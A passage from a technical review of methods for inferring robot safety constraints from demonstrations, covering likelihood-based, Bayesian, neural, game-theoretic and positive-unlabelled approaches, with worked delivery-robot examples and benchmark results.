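| Walker, forward speed | 97% | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT learned its constraint from 50,000 expert transitions, while ICSDICE also used another 200,000 that could include violations. But the policies in the table were also trained on those 200,000 transitions, after the learned constraint filtered them. The experiment therefore shows that CF-KKT can learn a constraint without unsafe data, but it doesn't show that the whole process can work without such data. The walker's 74 remaining violations show that mostly correct counterfactuals are not enough for a safe policy.

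In four simulated mazes, CF-KKT matched the shape of the forbidden area better than ICSDICE. The overlap between the learned and true areas, divided by the area of their union, averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. Zhang and colleagues marked the 15 per cent of the map with the highest constraint values as unsafe for every method, so the score measures how well a method ranks locations, but not how well it sets the threshold between safe and unsafe.

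CF-KKT needs both its counterfactual and KKT parts to locate the constraint boundary. In the ant task with a speed limit, the true constraint allows 77 per cent of the transitions in the additional data. A network trained only on counterfactuals allowed none of them, one trained only on the KKT part allowed 99 per cent, and one trained on both allowed 68 per cent. The KKT part is an approximation, because training with the conditions for whole trajectories was numerically unstable. Zhang and colleagues instead apply similar conditions to one transition at a time, with multipliers computed from the network's output or kept within fixed bounds. CF-KKT therefore cannot provide the inner approximation that the exact conditions do.

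It also needs the gradient of the reward, not just its value. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a network that predicted only values, violations in the half-cheetah task rose from 54 to 134 per 1,000 steps. Violations fell to 51 when the network also learned to match the true gradients, but those gradients aren't available to a learner that doesn't know the reward.

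## Lists of forbidden states, actions and features chosen by likelihood

Chou and colleagues certify regions by assuming that demonstrators satisfy the optimality conditions exactly. Scobee and Sastry allow for noisy demonstrators, so their method ranks candidate constraints by how probable each one would make the demonstrations, rather than proving that a region must be forbidden.

### How a prohibition makes the recordings more probable

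Their noisy demonstrators follow a model that Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. A trajectory with total reward R has the probability

e^(βR) / Z,

where β again sets how strongly reward matters, and Z is the sum of e^(βR) over all the trajectories that the environment allows.

Suppose the delivery robot can take four routes to a customer, the reward is minus the travel time in minutes, and β is 0.1. If the town has closed the market square, which the first route crosses, that route's probability falls to zero and the other three routes' probabilities increase in proportion to their original values.

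| Route | Minutes | Probability with nothing closed | Probability with the square closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market square | 18 | 40% | 0 |
| Street | 22 | 27% | 45% |
| Back lane | 25 | 20% | 33% |
| Towpath | 29 | 13% | 22% |

Suppose the learner has ten recordings, seven along the street and three along the lane. Closing the square divides the probability of each by 0.6, so the ten together become (1/0.6)¹⁰, or about 165, times as probable. The log-likelihood therefore rises by 10 ln(1/0.6), or about 5.1.

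A constraint that permits all N demonstrations and removes a share p of the expected behaviour raises the log-likelihood by N ln(1/(1 − p)). Only p depends on the constraint, so the best candidate removes the most expected behaviour without excluding a demonstration. Closing the towpath would remove 13 per cent and raise the log-likelihood by only 1.4, and closing the street would make seven of the demonstrations impossible. If all candidates were equally probable beforehand, the one with the highest likelihood is also the most probable afterwards.

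### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

The likelihood never falls when the learner adds a constraint that no demonstration breaks. If every set of state-action pairs were a candidate, the winner would forbid everything undemonstrated. Scobee and Sastry instead consider simple prohibitions one at a time, each covering a single state, a single action or a single feature. All three kinds compete on the share of behaviour they remove, so the learner can compare "never enter this cell" with "never move diagonally". The algorithm works as follows:

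1. Compute how a noisy demonstrator would behave under the constraints found so far.
2. For each candidate, find the share of the resulting trajectories that would break it at least once.
3. Discard the candidates that some demonstration breaks, and add the remaining one with the largest share.
4. Repeat until the improvement is too small.

The second step needs a modified calculation because the standard one counts visits. A robot that waits in the square for three steps makes three visits, but forbidding the square removes only one trajectory. If a new constraint leaves a state with no permitted action, the algorithm also forbids the actions that lead to that state, and repeats this until nothing changes.

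Finding the best combination of several constraints is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks a fixed number of sets to cover as much as possible. Here each constraint covers the trajectories it removes. The problem is NP-hard, but the greedy method has a known guarantee. After i rounds, it has removed at least

1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ

of what the best i constraints would have removed. This is everything after one round, 75 per cent after two and 70 per cent after three, and it never drops below 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent.

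A learner can meet this guarantee and still choose a constraint that does not exist. Suppose the town has closed its east and west gates but not the square between them. Without the closures, 20 per cent of trips would use the east gate and the square, 20 per cent the west gate and the square, 19 per cent only the east gate and 19 per cent only the west gate. Forbidding the square rules out 40 per cent of trips and forbidding either gate rules out 39 per cent, so the learner picks the square first. Adding one gate brings the total to 59 per cent. The two gates together would rule out 78 per cent, but 59 is just enough to meet the guarantee. A third round adds the other gate, but the square stays on the list because the algorithm never removes anything.

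The guarantee also doesn't apply to the log-likelihood. With ten demonstrations, the two gates would raise it by 15.1 and the greedy pair by 8.9, only 59 per cent as much.

### When to stop

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm stops adding constraints when the best remaining candidate constraint would reduce the gap between the demonstrated and predicted trajectories by no more than a threshold. They measure this gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the demonstrations, of the logarithm of the ratio of a trajectory's observed frequency to its predicted probability.

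A constraint that removes a share p of the current behaviour divides the probability of every demonstrated trajectory by 1 − p, which reduces the divergence by exactly ln(1/(1 − p)). To pass their threshold of 0.1, a constraint must therefore remove more than about 9.5 per cent of the behaviour that the earlier constraints left.

They chose this measure because, unlike the likelihood, it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. But more demonstrations provide stronger evidence. Once the square is off limits, the towpath has 22 per cent of the expected trips, so closing it passes the test. If the towpath is open, ten operators will all miss it by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The closure would pass the same test if a thousand operators had missed the towpath, which would be overwhelming evidence that it is closed.

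With a fixed threshold on the gain in log-likelihood, the decision would depend on the number of recordings. If the learner required a gain of 3, it would reject the towpath's closure after ten recordings, when the gain is 2.5, and accept it after twelve.

### A gridworld and sixteen walkers

The gridworld experiment had 81 cells, eight directions of movement and a reward for short paths. Two features marked some cells as green or blue. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm found state, action and feature constraints that matched true ones. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The start was in the bottom-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right, so demonstrations would rarely have included that move even if it were allowed.

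Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations. The method inferred more false constraints when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions could fit the demonstrations closely even though many of the constraints were false. This is expected, because the stopping rule doesn't depend on the amount of data.

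In one experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that the algorithm divided into cells one foot square. The algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle, but it also listed three cells outside the obstacle and missed some inside it. People who avoid the listed cells would rarely reach the missing ones, so adding those would have improved the likelihood very little. A robot approaching from another side could still hit the obstacle in the missing cells.

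A list of cells suits a grid better than a machine that moves continuously. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) approximates continuous motion with a table of states and actions. The method recovered constraints accurately on simulated pendulums with two and four state variables, even when the demonstrations covered only a small part of the state space. In higher dimensions, a neural network can replace the table while keeping the same likelihood, as in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

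### Separating luck from choice

The formula for trajectory probabilities holds exactly only when actions have predictable results. Suppose the robot can choose between a street that always takes 20 minutes and a route over a level crossing that is open half the time. The second route takes 5 minutes if the crossing is open and 35 if it is closed. Both routes average 20 minutes, so an operator who cares only about average time should choose each equally often.

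If the learner weights each trajectory by its probability times e^(βR), again with β = 0.1, it predicts that operators choose the crossing 70 per cent of the time. It also predicts that they find it open on 95 per cent of those trips, as if they could control whether it is open. If ten operators all take the street, this learner calculates that banning the crossing raises the log-likelihood by 12.1, but the correct increase is 10 ln 2, or 6.9.

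McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, replace the formula with a model called maximum causal entropy. At each step, the demonstrator's choice can depend only on what has already happened. Working backwards from the end of the task, the learner computes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + the expected value of V at the next state,

V(s) = ln Σ e^(Q(s,a)),

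with the sum running over the permitted actions. The probability of action a in state s is then e^(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Because Q averages over luck before anything is exponentiated, the street and the crossing get equal probabilities. (The rewards here already include β.)

To compare constraints, the learner computes F, the ratio of e^V at the start with the new constraint to e^V at the start without it. In an environment without randomness, F is the share of behaviour that the new constraint still allows, which was 0.6 for the closed square. A single backward pass gives F for all candidates, and McPherson and colleagues show that the amount of computation grows with the number of states and actions as it does without randomness.

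They also write that adding a constraint multiplies the likelihood of every demonstration by 1/F, but with random dynamics this is true only on average. Suppose half of all robots end up by chance beside the closed square, where an unconstrained operator would cross it half the time, and the other half end up too far away for the closure to matter. Then F is about 0.71, so the predicted gain in log-likelihood from ten demonstrations is 3.5. If eight of the ten robots ended up beside the square, the actual gain would be 8 ln 2, or 5.5. Such differences even out over many demonstrations, but in a small set they could change which candidate is chosen.

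Random dynamics also make an absolute ban hard to obey, since a robot on ice may slide into a forbidden square whatever its operator does. McPherson and colleagues give each forbidden state a risk limit, the highest acceptable probability of entering it on the next step. A limit of 0 bans the state, and a limit of 1 leaves it unconstrained. The learner sets each limit as low as it can without ruling out any action a demonstrator chose or leaving a neighbouring state with no permitted action.

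This calculation uses the risk that the operator accepted, so an operator who accepts a 10 per cent risk of sliding into the square shows the same tolerance whether or not the robot slides. But the limit applies to each step separately, so ten such steps in a row would carry a 65 per cent risk of sliding at least once.

The test used 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where each move had a 0.1 chance of going in a random wrong direction. The first five constraints the algorithm chose were real. The sixth was a mistake, at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. The algorithm also missed true constraints outside that area. All the risk limits were fixed at 0.25, so the experiment did not test whether the method can recover a demonstrator's tolerance for risk.

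### A probability for each constraint

The greedy algorithm puts the square and the towpath on the same list, although the evidence for the square is much stronger. A Bayesian learner preserves this difference by computing a probability for each possible set of constraints. It multiplies each set's prior probability by the likelihood of the demonstrations given that set, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that, before seeing the ten recordings, the learner gives the square and the towpath each an independent 10 per cent chance of being closed.

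| What is closed | Prior probability | Likelihood relative to no closure | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | 1 | 2% |
| Towpath only | 9% | 4 | 1% |
| Square only | 9% | 165 | 41% |
| Both | 1% | 2,036 | 56% |

Adding up the rows gives a 97 per cent probability that the square is closed, but only 57 per cent for the towpath. With priors of 50 per cent, the probabilities would have been 99.8 and 92 per cent, so the prior affects the result for the towpath much more than for the square.

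A grid of 81 cells has 2⁸¹ possible sets of forbidden cells, too many for a learner to fill in such a table. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) infers the posterior with Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL). According to Liu and colleagues, BICRL repeatedly samples a constraint set together with a penalty for breaking it, using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends time in each possibility in proportion to its posterior probability. The share of samples in which a cell is forbidden estimates the probability that it is forbidden.

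The likelihood is a product over single choices, so BICRL can learn from parts of trajectories and even from unconnected state-action pairs. A finite penalty also makes the inference less brittle. In the method of Scobee and Sastry, a single operator crossing the closed square permanently rules it out as a candidate. If crossing instead subtracts 3 from the exponent βR and an eleventh operator crosses, the closure still raises the log-likelihood by 2.3, though the evidence for it is weaker than before the violation.

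Liu and colleagues say BICRL uses the posterior from one run as the prior for the next. This is correct if each run uses new demonstrations. If a learner reused the same ten recordings, it would count their evidence twice, and the probability that the towpath is closed would rise from 57 to 94 per cent.

### Rankings instead of demonstrations

BICRL has to compute a new policy for every constraint set it considers, because the likelihood depends on everything else the demonstrator could have done. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) avoids this by having a person sort trajectories into groups such as good, bad and very bad. The learner is given the ordinary reward and samples, for each feature, whether it is a constraint and how large the penalty is.

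The probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another is

1 / (1 + e^(−(d − m))),

where d is β times the difference in their average reward per step, and m is a margin. With m = 0, this is the standard Bradley-Terry model. It already gives a probability of 99.3 per cent at d = 5, so the likelihood hardly improves if the penalty grows further, and the learner can't tell a bad violation from a terrible one. With m = 5, the same difference gives only 50 per cent, and d must reach 10 to restore the fit.

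Papadimitriou and Brown report that their method infers constraints of differing severity more accurately than earlier methods. In one simulated test, entering one region carried a penalty of 10 and entering another a penalty of 100, and the learner had to infer both penalties from grouped trajectories. Part of the method's accuracy comes from a person specifying how the gaps between groups should compare. The learner then tunes the margins to match.

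This approach needs recordings of bad behaviour, and producing them may be acceptable only in a simulator. Its confidence can also be too high. If a person sorts 30 trajectories into three groups of ten, the likelihood treats the 300 comparisons between groups as independent judgements.

### Planning with an uncertain constraint

A planner can use these probabilities to decide how cautious to be about a route. Suppose the towpath would save 5 minutes on a new delivery, but a fine for using it while it is closed is as bad as losing an hour. At a 57 per cent probability of closure, the expected fine is equivalent to losing 34 minutes, so the robot should avoid the towpath. It should use the towpath only if the probability of closure is below 5/60, or about 8 per cent.

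When a route passes through several places that may be unsafe, the planner should check the whole route against each sampled constraint set. In the 25-cell world of Chou and colleagues, four demonstrations left the safety of two cells uncertain, but implied that at least one was unsafe. If the three remaining possibilities are equally likely, each cell is unsafe with probability 2/3. Treating the cells as independent would give a path through both a 1/9 chance of being safe, when the chance is actually zero because at least one of the cells is unsafe.

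The posterior also shows where another demonstration would help most. The square is almost certainly closed, so the learner should ask for a delivery to a house on the towpath instead. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose using the posterior for this kind of active learning and for making policies robust.

Reducing the posterior to its mean loses much of this information. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Bayesian methods often return only the mean constraint. Liu and colleagues describe choosing a confidence level and using the matching quantile instead. Suppose a learner represents its belief about how permissible a trajectory is as a Beta(8, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 0.8. At 95 per cent confidence, a cautious learner would use 0.57. With ten times as much evidence, the distribution becomes Beta(80, 20), which has the same mean, but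 the cautious value rises to about 0.73. A developer can therefore keep collecting demonstrations until the cautious estimate is good enough for the task.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

All these probabilities assume that the learner has the correct reward. Suppose the square is open but its cobbles shake the parcels, and operators dislike this as much as 12 extra minutes of travel. They would use the square on only 17 per cent of trips, and the probability that ten trips all avoid it would be 0.16. A learner given only the travel times would calculate this probability as 0.006 and infer that the square is closed. Similarly, McPherson and colleagues suggest that a risk-sensitive model might describe human experts better. An operator who hates delays would avoid the level crossing even though its average time is the same, and the learner could mistake this for a ban.

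Scobee and Sastry treat β, which sets the assumed amount of noise, as part of the given reward, but changing it can change the list of constraints. At β = 0.1, the stopping rule accepts closing both the square and the towpath. At β = 0.5, a nearly optimal operator would hardly ever choose the towpath, so closing it removes only 2 per cent of the remaining behaviour and the rule rejects it. The gain from closing the square rises from 5.1 to 19.3.

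Finally, the learner can only find constraints among its candidates. Suppose the town forbids fast driving inside the pedestrian zone, and the candidates are a ban on entering the zone and a ban on fast driving. Operators drive slowly in the zone and fast elsewhere, so the demonstrations violate both candidates and the learner finds no constraint. If the bans were absolute, a Bayesian learner would give both a probability of zero, however many recordings it had. As with the hull, the learner needs a feature that counts fast steps inside the zone.

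## Neural classifiers of unsafe states and actions

A neural network can learn constraints without a list of candidates. For example, given a robot's location and speed, it can learn that a town forbids fast driving only inside the pedestrian zone, even if nobody proposed combining the two. However, a network this flexible can also represent a constraint that forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do.

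### The training loop

Most neural methods repeat the same steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much of the known reward as it can under the current constraint, which at first forbids little or nothing.
2. Run the policy in a simulator and record the states and actions it visits.
3. Update the network so that it gives the expert's state-action pairs higher safety scores and the policy's pairs lower ones.
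4. Go back to the first step, and stop when the policy's visits resemble the expert's.

Suppose the expert always drives around a closed market square. The first policy crosses the square because that route is faster. The expert never went there, so the network lowers the square's score, and the next policy has to find another route. These policies replace the higher-reward paths that Chou and colleagues sampled, and the learner can find them with ordinary reinforcement learning.

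### From the likelihood to a gradient

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* derives the network update from the likelihood that Scobee and Sastry use. Their constraint either permits a path or rules it out. The neural method, which later papers call maximum entropy constraint learning (MECL), instead gives each state-action pair a score ζ(s,a) between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. The score of a path, ζ(τ), is the product of the scores of its steps. A single step that scores 0.01 is enough to make a path nearly impossible, but so are many steps that score slightly below 1. For example, a path of 1,000 steps that each score 0.99 has a score of about 0.00004.

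A path with total reward R(τ) now has the probability e^(βR(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^(βR(τ)) ζ(τ) over all paths. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

L = (the average of βR(τ) + ln ζ(τ) over the demonstrations) − ln Z.

To improve the network, the learner needs the gradient of L with respect to the network's weights. The reward does not depend on these weights, so the first part contributes only the average gradient of ln ζ(τ). For the second part, the gradient of ζ equals ζ times the gradient of ln ζ, which gives

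gradient of ln Z = Σ [e^(βR(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z] × (gradient of ln ζ(τ)).

The square bracket is the probability of the path under the current constraint, so this sum is an average over the current policy's paths. The gradient of L is therefore

(average gradient of ln ζ over the expert's paths) − (average gradient of ln ζ over the policy's paths).

In the earlier example of the likelihood method, with four routes and ten recordings, suppose each route has its own score, starting at 0.5.

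| Route | Expert's share | Policy's share | Gradient for the log of the route's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market square | 0 | 40% | −0.40 |
| Street | 70% | 27% | +0.43 |
| Back lane | 30% | 20% | +0.10 |
| Towpath | 0 | 13% | −0.13 |

The square's score falls fastest, as it should. But the towpath's score also keeps falling towards zero, because lowering the score of a route that no expert took always raises the likelihood.

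Training can also lower the scores of demonstrated routes. Once the square and the towpath are at zero and the other two routes are at 1, the policy uses the lane on 43 per cent of trips, while the expert used it on 30 per cent. The gradient then lowers the lane's score to 0.58, where the shares match, so the lane is partly prohibited because of a chance feature of ten recordings.

MECL adds a regulariser that favours small constraints by subtracting δ(1 − ζ(τ)) for both the expert's paths and the policy's, with δ below 1 (0.5 or 0.6 in the experiments). A term like this is needed because halving the scores of all four routes would leave the likelihood alone unchanged.

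The regulariser is too weak to stop the towpath's score from falling, though, if each route has its own score and the learner averages the regulariser over paths as it does the likelihood. If the policy uses the towpath with probability p, the likelihood pushes its score ζ down at rate p/ζ, and the regulariser pushes it up at rate δp. The upward push is always smaller, since δ is below 1 and ζ is at most 1. If a safe but undemonstrated place keeps a high score, it is probably because the network generalises from similar places or because training stops early.

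### Reusing old trajectories

Training a new policy for every network update would be slow, so MECL makes up to ten updates per policy. To correct for the outdated policy, it gives each recorded state-action pair an importance weight equal to the pair's new score divided by its old one.

Suppose the updates lower the square's score from 1 to 0.5. The learner then counts each visit to the square as half a visit, which reduces the square's share from 40 to 20 per cent. The correct share is 25 per cent, because the weighted shares add up to only 80 per cent and need rescaling. The derivation omits the rescaling by assuming that Z has hardly changed. It also treats the steps of a path as independent, so a step on the road leading to the square keeps its full weight, even if a robot that avoids the square would no longer take that road.

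These approximations are reasonable only while the old and new policies are similar, so MECL stops updating the network when estimates of their Kullback-Leibler divergence exceed fixed limits. It uses one estimate for each direction of the divergence. One of them is wrong because its derivation inverts the ratio of scores partway through. For the change to the square's score, it gives an upper bound of −0.45, but the true divergence is about 0.05, and a divergence can never be negative. The bound for the other direction is correct, so the stopping rule still limits the updates. In tests on a simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, both the weights and the early stopping were important to MECL's success.

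The derivation also assumes that the policy's paths come from a noisy demonstrator in a deterministic environment, but the published settings give the policy no bonus for randomness. The second average in the gradient is therefore taken over a different distribution than the theory requires.

### Tests on familiar and unfamiliar robots

In one MECL experiment, an agent on a small racetrack earned a reward of 3 each time it moved onto a marked tile. An unconstrained agent stepped back and forth over one tile instead of driving laps. From a single expert recording, MECL learned a constraint that stopped this. In two other experiments, a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant could earn reward by running in any direction. Running backwards was easier, but the hidden constraint forbade positions below −3.

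MECL and a simpler method that adds ln ζ to the reward as a penalty both matched the expert in all three experiments, while a plain binary classifier did worse. When the constraints learned from the ant were applied to a point robot and an ant with two disabled legs, only MECL's let these robots earn as much reward as an expert. The constraints from the other two methods prevented all violations, but the robots earned less reward than agents trained without any constraint, probably because the constraints were too restrictive.

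In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) re-ran the half-cheetah experiment with the original code and dispute its conclusion about the binary classifier. They found that the classifier's forbidden region overlapped the true one as well as MECL's did. The difference in results came from the policy training. A binary classifier gives a score of about 0.5 to states that the expert and the policy visit equally often, so even a policy that copied the expert would keep incurring costs. Because the budget was zero, the multiplier on the cost kept growing and the policy's reward kept falling. When Peng and Billard treated only scores below 0.2 as unsafe, the reward eventually reached MECL's level. A policy's reward and violations are therefore not enough to judge how accurate the learned constraint is.

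### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim and colleagues treat the loop as a zero-sum game. Let J_r(π) be a policy's expected total reward, J_c(π) its expected total cost under a constraint c, and π_E the expert's policy. The learner considers a class of possible constraints and solves

minimise J_r(π_E) − J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_E) for every c in the class.

The policy should maximise reward while incurring no more cost than the expert under any constraint that might be the true one. A policy player and a constraint player take turns, as in the multi-task version. The policy player's cost limit is the expert's cost under the current constraint. The constraint player evaluates each constraint against all the policies so far, and a regularising term keeps its choice from changing too abruptly.

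The constraint player's regret is the difference between what it scored and what the best single constraint would have scored in hindsight. Kim and colleagues use an algorithm whose average regret per round, ε̄, shrinks towards zero. Their Theorem 3.1 states that at least one round produces a policy π with

J_c*(π) − J_c*(π_E) ≤ ε̄T and J_r(π) ≥ J_r(π_E),

where c* is the true constraint, T is the number of steps in an episode, and each step costs between −1 and 1. If T is 1,000 and ε̄ is 0.01, the policy's expected cost can exceed the expert's by at most 10.

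The statement about reward follows from the choice of budget. The expert's policy always meets it, so the best policy within the budget earns at least as much. For the statement about safety, note that each round's policy costs no more than the expert under that round's constraint. By the definition of regret, if the constraint player had used any one constraint throughout, the average excess cost could have been at most ε̄T higher. This applies to the true constraint too, provided that it is in the class. The policies' average excess cost under the true constraint is therefore at most ε̄T, and at least one of them is no worse than the average. (The published proof reverses a sign near the end, but the argument holds.)

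The theorem doesn't identify the right round, and the learner can't find it by measuring the true cost. Kim and colleagues choose a constraint using validation data. A learner could also keep all the policies and pick one at random at the start of each episode. The expected cost and reward of this mixture equal their averages over all rounds, so both inequalities hold for it.

The theorem requires the expert to be safe but doesn't require it to be optimal, so it applies more widely than the proofs that infer danger from shortcuts the expert didn't take. However, neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, which include solving every constrained problem exactly.

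The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the learner recovers the true constraint. Suppose the expert always took the street, and the learner assigns a cost of 1 to every step the expert never made. The resulting policy also takes the street, is as safe as the expert, and earns at least as much reward. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds even if the true constraint allows every other road in town.

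### Why several tasks make the constraint less strict

Kim and colleagues explain how a flexible classifier comes to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Training often rewards a policy for acting randomly, so the policy has some chance of visiting every state it can reach. The constraint player can then use any state the expert avoided to distinguish the policy from the expert, whether or not that state is dangerous.

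Their practical algorithm shows this clearly. It fits the network by least squares, with a target of 1 for the policy's data and −1 for the expert's, and the network's output is between 0 and 1. If the policy spends a share p of its time on some state-action pair and the expert a share q, the best fit is

(p − q) / (p + q),

or 0 if this is negative. A pair that the policy visits three times as often as the expert gets a cost of 0.5, and one that the expert never visits gets the full cost of 1.

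Demonstrations of other tasks provide evidence that some of these places are safe. In the multi-task game, a single constraint must apply to experts with different known rewards, and the learner discards any constraint under which any expert's total cost is above zero. For example, if one expert delivers to a house on the back lane, the learner discards every constraint that closes the lane.

The number of tasks needed depends on how many constraints the learner considers. If a wrong constraint would forbid the expert's behaviour on more than 10 per cent of tasks, the chance that K random tasks all fail to expose it is less than 0.9ᴷ. If there are 1,000 such constraints, 94 tasks are enough to expose all of them with 95 per cent probability. Kim and colleagues use a looser inequality, which would require about 530 tasks for this part of their proof. With only ten tasks, a wrong constraint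 that forbids the expert's behaviour on 10 per cent of tasks has a 35 per cent chance of going undetected.

Discarding constraints in this way could also remove the true one. Kim and colleagues assume that the experts' true cost is at most zero on average over tasks, but their algorithm requires it to be at most zero for every demonstrated expert. If an expert's true cost were above zero on one task and well below zero on others, the assumption would hold, but the algorithm would still discard the true constraint.

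In the single-task experiments, where a linear constraint was enough, the learned policies were roughly as safe as the theorem suggests. After ten rounds, the ant with the position limit earned 72 more reward than the expert, and its cost was 134 lower. The ant with the speed limit earned 47 more reward than the expert, but its cost was 22 higher.

Kim and colleagues also compared their method with that of Chou and colleagues, whose cost in the position task was 1,958 higher than the expert's. They could not run the original method on episodes of more than 1,000 steps, so they replaced its path sampler with reinforcement learning and its integer programme with a regression. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the certified version would perform.

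The maze experiment with ten tasks shows why the theorem guarantees safety but not recovery of the constraint. The learner matched the experts' reward and violations on every task after one round, but it recovered the maze's walls only over later rounds. When Kim and colleagues instead trained a separate network on each task, combining the ten outputs did not recover the maze. Taking the highest cost from any network forbids every place that at least one expert did not visit, and taking the average forbids places that most experts had no reason to visit. The demonstrations must be pooled before training so that one expert's path can correct what the network learns from another's.

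### Treating the policy's visits as unlabelled

A classifier trained to separate the policy from the expert treats every state the policy visits as unsafe. Peng and Billard point out that only some of these states are unsafe. Even a policy that crosses the closed square spends much of its trip on open streets. The expert's data are therefore positive examples of safe states, while the policy's data are an unlabelled mixture of safe and unsafe states. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning.

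The simplest method assumes that every safe state has the same chance f of carrying a label, which here means coming from a demonstration. Then

P(labelled given the state) = f × P(safe given the state).

The learner can train a classifier to tell the expert's data from the policy's, and treat a state as safe if its score is above f/2 instead of the usual ½. Suppose the expert's and the policy's data have equal weight, and the policy spends 40 per cent of its time in the closed square and the rest on the expert's streets. The classifier gives those streets a score of 1/(1 + 0.6), or about 0.63. Once the policy has learned to avoid the square, their score falls to 0.5. With a threshold of ½, small errors in the scores would then lead the classifier to mark many of the expert's streets as unsafe. Setting f to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.25, which leaves some room for error.

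The shifted threshold keeps safe places from being classified as unsafe when both the expert and the policy visit them, but it can't do this for the towpath. If the towpath is open and only the policy uses it, safe states do not all have the same chance of being labeled, and the classifier's score for the towpath is close to zero.

Peng and Billard make two further changes to the loop. They discard policy trajectories that earn less than the demonstration from the same starting point, since these give no reason to suspect a violation. They also keep a memory of the states that looked most unsafe in earlier rounds. Without it, once the policy has learned to avoid a forbidden region, the network receives no more data from there and can forget part of the region. In their experiments, MECL identified most of an obstacle, then forgot some of it, and the policy started to enter it again.

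The new method's forbidden regions overlapped the true ones better than MECL's did for a pair of walls and for an irregular obstacle. The overlap was similar for the two methods for the ant with a single straight boundary.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) drop the assumption that safe states are equally likely to be labeled, which they consider unrealistic in many tasks. Their revised method marks a state on the policy's high-reward trajectories as reliably unsafe if it is far enough from every demonstrated state. It then trains a classifier on only the demonstrations and the reliably unsafe states.

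In the market with known coordinates, the distance threshold determines which waypoints are selected. The operator drove through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 1), while the lower-effort route went through (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). The waypoint at (2, 0) is 1.41 blocks from the nearest demonstrated position, and the other two are 1 block away. A threshold of 1.2 blocks selects only (2, 0), which is forbidden. A threshold of 0.9 blocks would also select (1, 0) and (3, 0), which are on the edge of the market and safe.

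On a task that limited a robot arm's velocity, the overlap with the true unsafe set was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for MECL. The resulting policy broke the limit in 3.5 per cent of steps, compared with 28 per cent for MECL.

The results for a three-dimensional obstacle task are less favorable. Peng and Billard tried producing the policy with constrained reinforcement learning and with a formula that bends the arm's velocity away from the forbidden region.

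| Measure | Reinforcement learning | Velocity formula |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the truly unsafe region that the network found | 94% | 99.9% |
| Share of the network's unsafe region that was truly unsafe | 48% | 42% |
| Steps in which the policy was unsafe | 0.47% | 0.15% |
| Training time | 13.4 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

More than half of the space that the network classified as unsafe was safe. This did little harm here, because the arm could still reach its goals, but a new task might require it to pass through the misclassified space.

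The half-cheetah task has 18 state variables in different units, so Peng and Billard first standardised the data. They then guessed that about 80 per cent of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were unsafe and set the threshold to match. Users therefore have to supply some of the information that the demonstrations lack.

### A common benchmark

Comparing these methods is difficult when every paper uses its own tasks. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) provides a shared set of tests with five simulated robots and a motorway. The robots must respect a limit on their horizontal position. On the motorway, the other cars follow recordings of real traffic, and the controlled car may not exceed 40 metres per second or come within 20 metres of another vehicle. Nobody knows the exact limits that human drivers obey, so the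 demonstrators are agents trained with these limits.

The benchmark paper also introduced variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL). VICRL gives each state-action pair a Beta distribution over how permissible it is, instead of a single score. Training rewards fit to the demonstrations and penalizes distance from a prior distribution. The policy must satisfy constraints sampled from the learned distributions, so it behaves more cautiously where the network is uncertain. The table gives the share of test runs in which each policy broke the true constraint.

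| Task and limit | Reward penalty | Binary classifier | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, position | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant, position | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum, position | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker, position | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer, position | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

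VICRL also collected the most reward without violations on four of the seven tasks, but no method was best on every task. The reward penalty had the fewest violations on the motorway, partly because its agents hardly did the task. They earned rewards of −19 and −17, while the other methods' rewards were between about −1 and 5.

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of including unsafe demonstrations. Violations rose as the share of half-cheetah trajectories containing unsafe steps grew from 20 to 80 per cent. MECL performed best, though it too did much worse at 80 per cent. Moderate random noise in the robots' movements did little harm, and sometimes reduced violations because the networks learned stricter constraints.

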